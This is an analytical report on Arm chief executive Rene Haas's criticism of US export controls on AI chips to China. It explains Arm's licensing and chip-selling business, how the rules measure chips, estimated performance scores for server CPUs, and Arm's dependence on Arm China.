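# Rene Haas on US-China Chip Competition, Export Controls and Arm China

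## Haas, Arm and the US controls on chip exports

Rene Haas is the chief executive of Arm, a British company that designs processors and licenses the designs to other firms. Nearly every smartphone and a growing share of the computers in AI data centres use Arm designs. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Haas has publicly criticised the broader restrictions, arguing that they are hard to enforce and push China to build its own industry. He also has a commercial interest, because Arm earns a large share of its revenue in China. The way Arm makes money and the scope of the American rules have both changed a good deal since he took the job, and both matter in judging his argument.

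Haas came to Arm from Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for GPUs (graphics processing units, which do many calculations in parallel and are the main chips for training and running AI models). According to King (2022), in *New Arm CEO faces a long list of challenges*, he joined Arm in 2013 as vice president for strategic alliances, spent some time in China for the company, and in 2017 became president of the division that licenses its designs. He became chief executive in February 2022, on the day that SoftBank, the Japanese group that had bought Arm in 2016, abandoned a plan to sell it to Nvidia. Regulators around the world had opposed the sale, as had several of Arm's largest customers, who feared that Nvidia would restrict their access to designs they needed. Arm's business depends on supplying firms that compete with one another, and Haas took over just after that arrangement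 had nearly broken down.

SoftBank remains Arm's main owner. Haas sits on SoftBank's board and runs its international business, SoftBank Group International. On 23 November 2026 Arm announced a new agreement that keeps him as chief executive until 2033 and said he would become SoftBank's vice chairman on 1 December, according to the company statement in TechPowerUp's *Arm CEO Rene Haas Affirms Long-Term Commitment*. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive earlier that month, as Inquisitr reported in *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). *Arm just settled the biggest rumor swirling around its leadership* (Udinmwen, 2026) described rumours that Nvidia had approached Haas about the job.

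### How Arm earns its money

For most of its history Arm sold no chips. Customers pay it a licence fee for access to a design, then a royalty on every chip they ship that contains it. In a hypothetical example, a chip company pays Arm $10 million for access to a processor design and two years later sells a phone chip built around it for $40. At a 3 per cent royalty, Arm collects $1.20 per chip, or $60 million if the company ships 50 million chips. Arm buys no silicon and runs no factory, so almost all of that money is gross profit.

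In *Message from Arm CEO*, Haas (2026) reported revenue of $4.92 billion for the year to March 2026, of which $2.61 billion came from royalties and $2.31 billion from licences and other income. Gross margin was 98.2 per cent. He also pointed out that many chips stay in production for a decade or more, so a licence signed today brings in royalties far into the future. If an export rule blocks a licence, Arm loses the fee at once and the royalties over many later years, so a single year's revenue is a poor guide to what the rule has cost the company.

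Over time Arm has sold customers a larger part of the finished product. Some customers, including Apple, license only the instruction set, the basic code through which software controls a processor, and design their own processors to run it. Others license a complete processor core. More recently Arm has offered compute subsystems, in which its engineers have already joined the separate blocks and tested them. In Thompson's *An Interview with Arm CEO Rene Haas About Selling Chips*, Haas estimated that a subsystem holds about 95 per cent of the licensed design material on a chip. The customer still has to add parts such as the memory controllers. Some customers told Arm that using subsystems saved them a year or more, and Arm earns a higher royalty on each chip.

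Arm took the last step on 24 March 2026, when it launched the AGI CPU, a finished server processor under its own brand. A CPU, or central processing unit, is the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's programs. In an AI data centre, it schedules work for the GPUs, handles their output and runs the ordinary software that AI agents use. Haas told Thompson that the chip grew out of talks with Meta, the owner of Facebook, about licensing a subsystem. Around mid-2025, Meta asked Arm to build the whole chip instead and did not object to Arm selling it to others.

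Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a server processor sells for $5,000. If a customer makes it under licence and pays a 5 per cent royalty, Arm receives $250 and has almost no costs. If Arm sells the chip itself, it receives the full $5,000 but must first pay perhaps $2,500 for manufacture, packaging and testing. Its revenue is twenty times higher and its gross profit about ten times higher, but its gross margin falls by about half. Arm also takes on risks that its customers used to carry, such as unsold stock and a shortage of factory capacity.

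Haas expects Arm's new chip business to outgrow its older business. His target is revenue of about $25 billion in the year to March 2031, with more than $15 billion of it from chips. To meet that target, a product line that began in 2026 would have to bring in about three times the whole company's revenue in its last full year. In its July 2026 results letter, Arm put customer demand for the AGI CPU above $2 billion over its fiscal years 2027 and 2028, twice the opportunity it had first described, and mentioned new customers in both the United States and China.

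### From design to device

A chip passes through several companies before anyone uses it. Arm supplies a processor design to a chip designer such as Qualcomm, which combines it with other parts, like graphics and radio circuits, into a complete chip. The chip designer sends the plans to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The largest foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. The foundry makes the chips on silicon discs in a factory called a fab. The chips then go for packaging and testing, often at a specialist firm, and finally to the maker of the phone or server. For the AGI CPU, Arm designs the complete chip as well as the processor.

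| Stage | Phone chip under licence | AGI CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Processor design | Arm | Arm |
| Complete chip design | Licensee, such as Qualcomm | Arm |
| Manufacture | Foundry | Foundry |
| Finished product | Phone | Data-centre server |
| What Arm receives | Licence fee and royalty | Price of the chip |

Export controls are rules that forbid companies from sending certain goods or technology abroad, or require a government licence to do so. These export licences are unrelated to the licences that Arm sells. The American controls cover technology for making advanced chips, the machines inside a fab, the chips themselves and, since November 2026, the customers who rent computing time on them.

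### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers these rules. On 7 October 2022 it released the first of the current series, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which placed new controls on certain advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and goods intended for supercomputers in China. A second part of the rule covered equipment for making advanced chips. The bureau justified the controls by saying that China could use such computing power to develop weapons and surveillance systems, and to train AI models that would help with both.

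A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rule. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, replaced the original technical test for chips with a simpler one. It also extended the licence requirement to many more countries, to stop buyers routing chips through China's neighbours, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it took delivery. For such companies the bureau applies a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses a licence unless the applicant gives good reason to grant one.

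The 2023 document also includes the bureau's replies to public comments, some of which raise complaints that Haas would make. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the rule was too broad and that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American suppliers. The bureau replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and meant to keep them as focused as possible. It told commenters who wanted more notice that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. The bureau judged the security risk to be greater than the risk of substitution, but gave no estimate of how much substitution it expected.

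### How the rules measure a chip

The main yardstick in the regulations is Total Processing Performance, or TPP. The definition appears in full in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Numbers with 16 bits are more precise than those with 8, but take more work to process. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

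A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers therefore has a TPP of 300 × 16, or 4,800. (The 300 already counts each multiply-accumulate step as two operations, as a manufacturer's data sheet would.) A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP. Many chips can work at more than one bit length, and the TPP of such a chip is its highest score.

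The top category of controlled chips starts at a TPP of 4,800. A chip that scores as low as 1,600 also falls into it if its "performance density", which is its TPP divided by the area of its advanced circuitry in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. At a TPP of exactly 1,600, that means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less. Without the density test, a manufacturer could divide one powerful chip into several small ones, each below the limit, and a buyer could reconnect them. A lower category covers certain less dense chips that score 1,600 or more. Both categories exclude chips that score below 4,800 if their makers don't design or market them for data centres. The eCFR, the US government's online compilation of federal regulations, has the same thresholds.

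The bureau's examples of controlled chips include GPUs and several other kinds of AI processor, but not CPUs. However, the entry covers any integrated circuit with a digital processing unit, so a CPU with a high enough score would be controlled. A chip such as the AGI CPU has to go through the same calculation as a GPU.

### From the worldwide plan to remote access

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued much broader export controls in its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and added controls on the weights of certain AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, although the text remained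 in the regulations for another eighteen months.

Under a narrower rule from the same month, a foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in the top controlled category and is meant for a data centre, unless it has acceptable evidence to the contrary. An approved or authorised chip designer can supply that evidence by certifying the chip's performance. Another way to rebut the presumption requires the chip to have fewer than 30 billion transistors. The rule gave foundries a role in enforcement and meant that a designer's status with the US government affected its manufacturing.

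The Trump administration tightened the controls before it loosened them. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence to export its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to be weak enough to stay within the earlier limits. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the far more powerful H200 if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth.

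That ceiling is more than four times the level at which the top category begins, but the conditions are strict. The exporter must certify that American customers will face no delays and that the sales will not divert foundry capacity from them. It may ship to China no more than half as much of a product as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. Only exports from the United States qualify for the easier review.

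Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* reports that some Republicans argued China would come to rely on a good but second-tier American chip, since Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips remained off limits. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, thought the ban on military use nearly impossible to enforce. A licence also does not guarantee a sale. Reuters reported the same week that Chinese customs authorities had told agents that the H200 could not enter the country.

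The most recent rule deals with chips that never enter China. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy certain chips could therefore rent time on them in a third country. The bureau says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the new rule is meant to close this route.

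The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That equals 2,500 chips at the 4,800 threshold, or fewer than 600 just under the January ceiling. Separate sites count as one if their operator runs them as a unified whole. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule and added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the bureau saw a risk that chips would be diverted to China. Beijing condemned the curbs and promised "necessary measures", according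 to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026).

### Why the rules reach a British company

Arm is subject to US export controls even though it has its headquarters in Cambridge and a Japanese parent. King says this is because Arm has design teams in the United States. American export law depends more on the goods and technology than on the seller's nationality. If engineers in the United States develop a controlled design, sending it to a customer in China is an export. The law also covers "re-exports" of American technology from one foreign country to another, so it still applies if the design goes to Cambridge first.

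Under the foreign direct product rule, US controls can also cover a chip made abroad if its production relied on certain US technology, software or equipment. Foreign products with only a small share of controlled US content are ordinarily exempt, but Morrison Foerster notes that exporters cannot use this exemption under the remote-access rule of November 2026. Arm may therefore need US permission for a design it licenses or for a chip that a foundry in Asia makes for it. Whether it does depends on the product's technical classification, the destination country, and the customer's identity and intended use.

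## What Haas has said about export controls, and how it holds up

Haas has discussed export controls mostly in short answers to interviewers, and he makes two independent arguments. The first is that controls drive China to build its own technology ecosystem, which could later compete with the Western one in other countries. The second is that CPUs have so many uses that regulators cannot block the CPUs that matter for AI without blocking nearly all of them.

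### His statements from 2023 to 2026

Haas commented on the Biden administration's revised rules at a Wall Street Journal conference in California on 17 October 2023, the day they were released. According to Bloomberg's *US needs smarter plan to cut off China’s chip supply, Arm CEO*, he said that cutting off China with a list of critical components was "a hard problem to solve". He pointed out that a GPU needs a CPU, memory and power amplifiers around it, and that the full list of parts on a circuit board is long. Arm was still working through the notice of about 450 pages. Haas doubted the method but did not say whether he agreed with the aim.

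The Asia Business Daily's *ARM CEO Questions Effectiveness of US Semiconductor Export Controls* linked the new rules to Nvidia's A800, a weaker chip Nvidia had made for China to stay within the 2022 limits. The A800 gives Haas's complaint some support, because a company that knows the limit can design a product just below it. However, the government took only about a year to close that gap.

By December 2024 Haas was speaking more broadly. In *Arm CEO Rene Haas on the AI chip race*, an interview by Heath published in The Verge, he said the American and Chinese economies were so closely connected that a "hard break" would be more difficult than it looked on paper. He listed what goes into a chip, from design software and Arm's designs to the raw materials for the wafers, and concluded that no single policy would fit all of it. He also said investment in Chinese start-ups had slowed sharply.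 He was unsure whether this was because investors could no longer sell their stakes easily or because the start-ups could not get key technology, and only the second cause would count as an effect of the controls.

In June 2025 he told Bloomberg that the controls were harmful as well as difficult to apply. Narrowing access to technology and forcing other ecosystems to grow "makes the pie smaller", he said (SupplyChainBrain, *Arm CEO Sides With Nvidia Against U.S. Export Limits on China*). The Trump administration had restricted Nvidia's H20 two months earlier, and Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion of Chinese revenue in one quarter. Haas described Arm's own footprint in China as "quite significant". He also said he had spent more time in Washington in the previous year and a half than in the rest of his career, so by then he was also lobbying on the subject.

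He gave his fullest account of the harm in September 2025, in the All-In Podcast's *Arm CEO Rene Haas on AI*. David Sacks, a host and then President Trump's AI adviser, asked what would happen to innovation if the government regulated chips heavily. The question was friendly, since Sacks had just criticised the people in Washington who wanted more licensing. Haas agreed that governments had traditionally left semiconductors alone. That is not quite right, because the United States had for many years controlled exports of fast computers with a performance formula, which it replaced in 2006.

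Haas was much more specific in June 2026, when he told Reuters at a trade show in Taipei that the United States would find it nearly impossible to ban exports of AI CPUs to China. Arm had begun selling such a CPU ten weeks earlier.

Since 2023, Haas has consistently presented the supply chain as too interconnected for simple rules. In these interviews he asked for balance and quicker licences, not an end to all controls. His argument has changed mainly from doubting that the controls would work to warning that they would backfire. He has also moved from discussing the industry's problems in general to discussing a product that Arm itself sells.

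### The argument that controls create a second ecosystem

An ecosystem here means processors together with the software, tools and developers that depend on them. Haas has never set out the argument in full, but his interviews supply the steps:

1. Software ties users to a processor. In Campbell (2025), in *Rene Haas on What Makes Arm's Chips Indispensable*, he said that developers write phone applications for Arm from the start and that converting them to another CPU would be "an enormous task".
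2. China currently shares the world's software. Chinese phones run a version of Android and use the applications written for it, and Chinese cars use driver-assistance software that Arm, Qualcomm and Nvidia helped to create.
3. If the United States cuts off a computing architecture, countries with enough skilled people and technology "will find a way" around the problem.
4. The result is "two parallel universes", and buyers in other countries might then choose the Chinese one.

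The first step is sound, but it also weakens the third. If moving software away from Arm is an enormous task, China faces it too, and a Chinese replacement will take years to attract developers. Once customers had switched, the same difficulty would make it hard for Western companies to win them back. This suggests that a short restriction would do little of the damage Haas describes, and that the damage would grow the longer the controls lasted.

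His evidence for the second step comes from phones and cars, but the American rules mainly restrict chips for AI data centres. A Chinese phone maker can keep using Arm processors and Android whatever happens to Nvidia's sales. In September 2025, almost three years after the controls took effect, Haas said that Chinese software still looked much like the West's, so the split had not happened in the part of the market Arm knows best. He may still be right about AI chips, but they depend on different software, so evidence from phones and cars can't show that he is.

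The evidence of substitution is better for AI chips. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, said in 2025 that Chinese competitors were filling the space American companies had left, and called Huawei "quite formidable". Nvidia had lost billions in sales, so he had strong reason to stress the point. Haas said in April 2026 that China was "making lots of headway" towards self-sufficiency in chips (Semafor, *‘Every continent’ should have advanced chipmaking facilities, says ARM CEO*, 2026).

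American officials have also taken the risk seriously. In comments on the first set of rules, one company warned the Bureau of Industry and Security that controls on less sensitive goods would lead foreign manufacturers to design American parts out of their products. The bureau declined to narrow the rules, but in reply to another comment it said it would watch for this trend and could change the rules in response.

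It is much harder to say how much of China's progress the controls caused. Haas said in April 2026 that China had been pursuing self-sufficiency for some years. If Beijing would have paid for a domestic chip industry anyway, the controls can only have sped it up, and nothing in his interviews indicates by how much.

The H200 provides a partial test, since Chinese customs barred the chip just as Washington was easing its sale. Haas could say that Beijing had learned from the earlier controls not to rely on American supply. A supporter of controls could answer that Beijing wanted its own industry anyway, so selling it more American chips would not have kept it dependent. The episode fits both accounts, but it counts against the hope that relaxing the rules would quickly restore a shared market.

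Substitution alone also doesn't show that the controls have failed. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) described the October 2023 rules as a bet that time and innovation were on America's side, even as China tried to replace American technology faster. On this view, the policy can succeed even if China's industry grows, as long as Chinese chips remain well behind. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, defended a version of this position in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He argued that the most advanced AI would soon require millions of chips and that only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting them. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so he has a commercial interest too.

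More recent evidence supports his view of the short term. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The report relies on unnamed sources and concerns one company's expectations. Still, Moonshot would have little reason to expect such a delay if Chinese chips were already a good substitute, so a leading Chinese developer apparently still depended on American hardware four years after the first controls.

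Much of the disagreement is therefore about time horizons. If the next few years of AI development matter most, delaying each generation of Chinese models by six months or more may justify a large loss of sales. If the aim is for most of the world to be using Western processors in 2040, the same delay looks too small to justify giving China a reason to abandon them. Haas takes the longer view, which is natural for the head of a company that collects royalties over decades. The last step of his argument has the least support, as he gave no example of a country other than China that had chosen a Chinese ecosystem over a Western one.

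His complaint about slow licences does not depend on any of this. Sacks said an application takes months at best and some had waited two years, by which time the chip was obsolete. Haas replied that Arm might have a couple of applications that had waited about that long. A two-year delay can have the same effect as a refusal, but the applicant gets no decision or reason and cannot plan around it. Even someone who favours strict controls could agree that the government should decide faster.

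### Whether a rule could single out AI processors

Haas's CPU argument is narrower and easier to check. In *Arm Holdings CEO says US would have difficulty banning AI CPU*, Cherney reports Haas saying that regulators could limit performance and memory bandwidth for GPUs but would struggle to do so for CPUs. "They would have to limit everything," Haas said. In an earlier version of the story, Cherney also quoted him comparing CPUs to oil because so many applications depend on them.

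The AGI CPU is an example of what he means. In *Introducing the Arm AGI CPU 1OU Dual Node Reference Server*, Agrawal says Arm recommends it for databases and ordinary cloud software as well as for coordinating AI systems. A customer can switch the processor between these uses by changing the program it runs.

An estimate of its TPP shows how far it is from the existing limits. According to Arm's product brief, the largest version has 136 cores, each with two 128-bit vector units, and runs at up to 3.2 GHz with all cores active. A vector unit applies one instruction to many numbers at once. The cores also support matrix instructions for 8-bit numbers, which produce the highest operation count. Arm's *Signed 8-bit integer matrix multiply-accumulate to 32-bit integer* defines one such instruction, which multiplies a 2×8 matrix by an 8×2 matrix for every 128 bits. Each of the result's four entries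 takes eight multiplications and eight additions, for a total of 64 operations.

If each unit completes one of these instructions per clock cycle, the peak rate is:

136 cores × 2 units × 64 operations × 3.2 billion cycles per second ≈ 55.7 trillion operations per second

TPP ≈ 55.7 × 8 bits ≈ 446

(The 64 already includes the official formula's factor of 2.) The estimate is less than a tenth of the 4,800 threshold and well below the 1,600 at which the rule for dense chips starts. If the cores could complete twice as many matrix instructions per cycle, the score would be about 890, still under both limits.

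The United States would need a much lower threshold to control the AGI CPU by its score. The table gives the same estimate for two other server processors. One is Nvidia's Grace, a 72-core Arm-based CPU that Nvidia pairs with its GPUs. The University of Jena's *Microbenchmarks* gives Grace's data-sheet speed as 3.1 GHz and explains how to calculate peak rates for this type of core. The estimate assumes four matrix instructions per cycle. The other is Intel's Xeon Platinum 8480+, a general-purpose server chip launched in 2023 with matrix units built into each core.

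| Processor | Cores | 8-bit operations per core per cycle | Clock speed | Estimated TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI CPU, 64-core version | 64 | 128 | 3.2 GHz | 210 |
| AGI CPU, 136-core version | 136 | 128 | 3.2 GHz | 446 |
| Nvidia Grace | 72 | 256 | 3.1 GHz | 457 |
| Intel Xeon Platinum 8480+ | 56 | 2,048 | 2.0 GHz | 1,835 |

A threshold of 400 would catch the largest AGI CPU, but also Grace and a Xeon that companies bought for ordinary office and web servers. It would miss the 64-core AGI CPU, which can do the same coordinating work. The Xeon, an older general-purpose chip, scores about four times as high as the AGI CPU, which Arm designed for AI data centres. A threshold of 1,600 with no density test would catch the Xeon and miss every version of the AGI CPU.

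Haas is therefore right about this measure, though for a slightly different reason from the one he gave. Regulators could easily set a performance threshold for CPUs, but TPP mostly counts matrix arithmetic, and a CPU in an AI data centre is valuable mainly for other work. Memory bandwidth would not separate CPUs for AI data centres from other server CPUs either. The AGI CPU has a little over 800 gigabytes per second, about a sixth of what Nvidia's H200 has, and it uses twelve channels of the same standard memory as other servers.

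The US government has faced this problem before. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), officials concluded that their old formula treated cheap, widely available microprocessors as equivalent to specialised high-end machines, which mattered more for national security. They replaced it with one that gave extra weight to vector processors, which those specialised machines used. This worked because the two kinds of computer had different hardware. Haas's argument would weaken if CPUs for AI developed a feature that ordinary servers lacked, such as a special link to GPUs, because a rule could then use that feature to identify them.

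### Controlling the buyer instead of the chip

All of this assumes that a rule must identify chips by their characteristics, but export controls can also depend on the buyer and the intended use. The October 2022 controls on goods for Chinese supercomputers work this way and apply regardless of an individual part's performance. One company complained that they could cover a standard laptop. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed that its own concern was unclear, and gave a chip for a server that is going into a supercomputer as an example of a covered component.

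An AGI CPU for such a machine would therefore need a licence despite its low score. The rules define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 million billion 64-bit calculations per second, or 200 million billion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. By the same method as above, one AGI CPU can perform about 3.5 trillion 64-bit calculations per second, so a system using only CPUs would need roughly 29,000 of them to reach the threshold. A system that also used GPUs would need far fewer CPUs.

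The United States has used this approach with CPUs. In 2015 it refused to let Intel supply Xeon processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the fastest in the world. The Commerce Department had put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on its Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, because it believed their computers supported work on nuclear explosives. Other Chinese customers could still buy the same processors.

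Later events are more favourable to Haas. In June 2016 another Chinese supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world ranking with processors designed in China. Chinese engineers had been developing that processor family for years, so the refusal cannot have started the effort, but it also did not keep China from the top of the ranking.

Controls on buyers also become harder to enforce as the number of buyers grows. A supercomputing centre is a large public institution with a known address, but commercial AI companies can buy through subsidiaries and resellers, or add processors to an existing site a few at a time. One commenter told the bureau that a Chinese operator could quietly upgrade a computer past the limit after the sale. The bureau promised to keep adding supercomputer operators to the Entity List, but said it did not expect sellers to obtain a statement from every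 computer user in China. To keep AI CPUs from Chinese technology companies in general, including ByteDance, which Arm named as a customer on the day of Haas's interview, Washington would have to list a great many firms or require a licence for almost every server processor sold to China. The second option is close to what Haas meant by limiting everything.

### Talks with China about AI safety

Haas is more hopeful about cooperation on AI safety than his warnings about separate ecosystems might suggest. Asked on the All-In Podcast whether the United States and China could work together or were bound to fight, he called himself an optimist. He thought people in China had the right attitude to guardrails and safety checks for AI. He cautiously compared AI to nuclear weapons, saying that countries with the capability must be willing to talk and that, in his experience, China had been. He based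 this on his own conversations there and named no official or proposal. The impression of an executive with many Chinese contacts is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in a formal agreement.

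## What company records show about Arm's business in China

Arm's shares trade in New York, so the company has to file its accounts and a description of its risks with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue over a false statement that matters to the share price, and independent auditors check the annual accounts, though not the quarterly ones. Arm has to give a figure in its filings for its Chinese business, which Haas can simply call "quite significant" in an interview.

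Lawyers write the list of risks in a company filing partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so it includes nearly everything that might go wrong and gives little indication of how likely any of it is. A warning there is weak evidence of future harm, but an admission that harm has not happened is more useful because it does not serve the list's purpose.

Arm needs export licences to supply certain high-performance processors to China, and its *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) describes these licences as difficult to obtain. However, Arm says its inability to sell those processors there has had no material impact on its business so far. It has met demand by licensing other processor cores that fall below the export thresholds.

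In accounting, "material" means large enough to affect an investor's decision, and a company of Arm's size could lose tens of millions of dollars without the loss being material. Haas had said in June 2025 that narrowing access to technology "makes the pie smaller", but by March 2026 the controls had not made a large difference to Arm, whatever they had done to Nvidia.

### How Arm China works

Most Chinese chip companies get Arm's designs from Arm China, a separate company based in Shenzhen. In 2018 Arm sold 51 per cent of it for $775 million to a group of investors led by Hopu, a Chinese investment firm. Arm's present stake runs through a holding company called Acetone, according to *Form 6-K* (2026), Arm's report for the quarter to June 2026.

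| Company | Owners |
|---|---|
| Arm China | Acetone, 48.2%; other investors, mainly Chinese, 51.8% |
| Acetone | SoftBank, 90%; Arm, 10% without votes |

Arm's indirect share of Arm China is therefore 10 per cent of 48.2 per cent, or about 4.8 per cent. Haas has also sat on Arm China's board, which gives him a say but not control. SoftBank's holding is much larger but still just under half, so SoftBank needs at least one other investor's support to win a shareholder vote.

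Money from a Chinese chipmaker reaches Arm in three steps:

1. The chipmaker signs its licence with Arm China and pays it the fee and royalties.
2. Arm China keeps part of the money and passes the rest to Arm under a licence agreement between the two companies.
3. Arm records what it receives as revenue. In the quarter to June 2026 this came to $189.4 million, about 95 per cent of everything it earned from customers based in China.

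The licence agreement is worth far more to Arm than its stake in Acetone. Arm valued the stake at $51.5 million at the end of June, roughly a quarter of what the agreement brought in over three months.

Depending on one intermediary also exposes Arm to late or missing payments. At the end of June, Arm China owed Arm $308.3 million, more than a quarter of everything customers owed the company, although China supplied less than a sixth of that quarter's revenue. Arm had set aside $31 million for customers who might not pay, including $28.3 million for Arm China. It added nothing to the Arm China provision during the quarter, so the risk had apparently not grown.

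### China's share of Arm's revenue

In its 2023 listing prospectus, Arm said China provided about 25 per cent of its revenue in the year to March 2023. Two years later China's share had fallen to 18.7 per cent, or $749 million out of $4.01 billion, according to Stock Analysis' *Arm Holdings plc (ARM)*. Revenue from China grew in dollars over those two years, but Arm's sales elsewhere grew faster.

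The latest quarterly figures look weaker. Arm earned $200 million from Chinese customers in the quarter to June 2026, down from $209 million a year earlier, while its total revenue rose from $1,053 million to $1,289 million. China's share of revenue therefore fell from 19.8 to 15.5 per cent. Part of the growth elsewhere came from consulting work for SoftBank, revenue from which rose from $126.1 million to $192.9 million. Excluding that work, China's share fell by about the same amount, from 22.5 to 18.2 per cent.

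One weak quarter does not prove that the controls were responsible, because Arm records much of its licence income when it delivers a design, and a single large contract can move the figures. iTiger's *ARM Holdings (ARM.US) FY2026 Q2 Earnings Call*, a summary of Arm's discussion with analysts in November 2025, reports record Chinese demand that quarter, mainly because of licences, including one major deal. Royalties grew steadily. A slump in phone sales would also reduce Arm's Chinese royalties under any export rules. In the quarter to September 2026 Arm's revenue rose 27 per cent, but Hsiao (2026), in *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties*, attributes most of the gain to licensing. Royalties rose only 8 per cent, partly because expensive memory chips held back smartphone sales.

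Arm's executives gave no sign of damage at the time either. According to Statementdog's *Arm Holdings PLC (ARM) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary of the July 2025 call, they told analysts that China was performing in line with other markets and that the recent GPU controls had no marked effect. China's share for the quarter is 21 per cent in the summary but 19.8 per cent in Arm's later filing, which is the better source.

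These percentages understate how much Arm depends on Chinese buyers, because Arm assigns revenue to the country where its customer is headquartered. In Arm's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Haas mentioned forthcoming flagship phones from the Chinese companies OPPO and vivo that would use Arm's newest phone technology. The royalty on such a phone counts as Taiwanese if the chip comes from MediaTek and American if it comes from Qualcomm. A fall in Chinese phone sales would therefore also reduce the revenue Arm reports for other countries.

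### The dispute over Allen Wu

In 2020 Arm learned how little control it had over Arm China. That June, Arm China's board voted 7 to 1 to dismiss Allen Wu, its chairman and chief executive, over a conflict of interest, but Wu refused to leave. He held the company seal, a stamp that makes documents binding on a Chinese company, and the authorities in Shenzhen still listed him as Arm China's legal representative, the person entitled to act in its name. Banks, courts and officials could therefore keep dealing with him despite the vote.

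Wu was still running Arm China when Haas became Arm's chief executive in February 2022. By then Arm had lost control of the venture's management. Wu had fired people Arm had appointed, and he and Arm were fighting in court. Haas told King that the end of the Nvidia sale gave Arm "a little bit of clear air" to settle the matter. "We will get a result because China is a very important market," he said. He added that the venture's revenue and profits had grown despite the dispute.

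By the end of March 2022, Arm had also exchanged its direct stake in Arm China for the small holding in Acetone. SoftBank was then preparing to list Arm's shares, and the exchange meant that investors would not be buying a large stake in a company whose chief executive Arm could not remove.

The settlement came on 29 April, when Arm (2022), SoftBank and Hopu announced that Arm China's board had unanimously appointed Liu Renchen and Eric Chen as joint chief executives. Chen ran the Chinese operations of SoftBank's investment unit. More importantly, the Shenzhen authorities had accepted Liu as legal representative, which the 2020 vote had failed to achieve. Haas had kept his promise in less than three months, although the result also depended on Hopu and local officials.

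Under the new management, Arm China remained majority Chinese-owned and kept the exclusive right to license Arm's designs to Chinese customers. It would also continue developing its own designs, which could one day compete with Arm's. Three years later, Arm's *Form 20-F* (2025) still listed the concentration of revenue in China and the reliance on Arm China among the company's main risks, and warned that neither Arm nor SoftBank controlled Arm China's operations. If the relationship broke down, Arm would have no other established way to reach most of its Chinese customers. Relaxing American export rules would not remove this risk.

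### Why Arm can sell a chip but not the design inside it

The AGI CPU contains cores from Neoverse V, Arm's fastest family of server designs. In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, could not obtain Neoverse V designs because Arm had concluded that the American and British governments would not approve the export. Yet in 2026 Arm began taking Chinese orders for the AGI CPU, which is a finished chip rather than a design.

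The explanation is that a customer can learn more from a design than from a finished chip. A company that licenses a design receives a detailed description of the processor's circuits and help from Arm's engineers in using it. It can then build its own chip around the design and order as many copies as it likes from a foundry, and a government cannot take back a design that the company's engineers have already studied. A company that buys a finished chip can run programs on it, but would find it extremely hard to reconstruct the design from the silicon. It also has to come back to Arm for more chips, and a government can stop those deliveries.

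Export rules therefore treat the two separately. Entry 3E002 on the US control list covers technology for developing or producing powerful processor cores. One of its tests is whether a core can produce more than four 64-bit floating-point results per clock cycle. Floating-point numbers are the format computers use for most scientific calculation. The test applies to each core individually, regardless of how many the final chip will contain.

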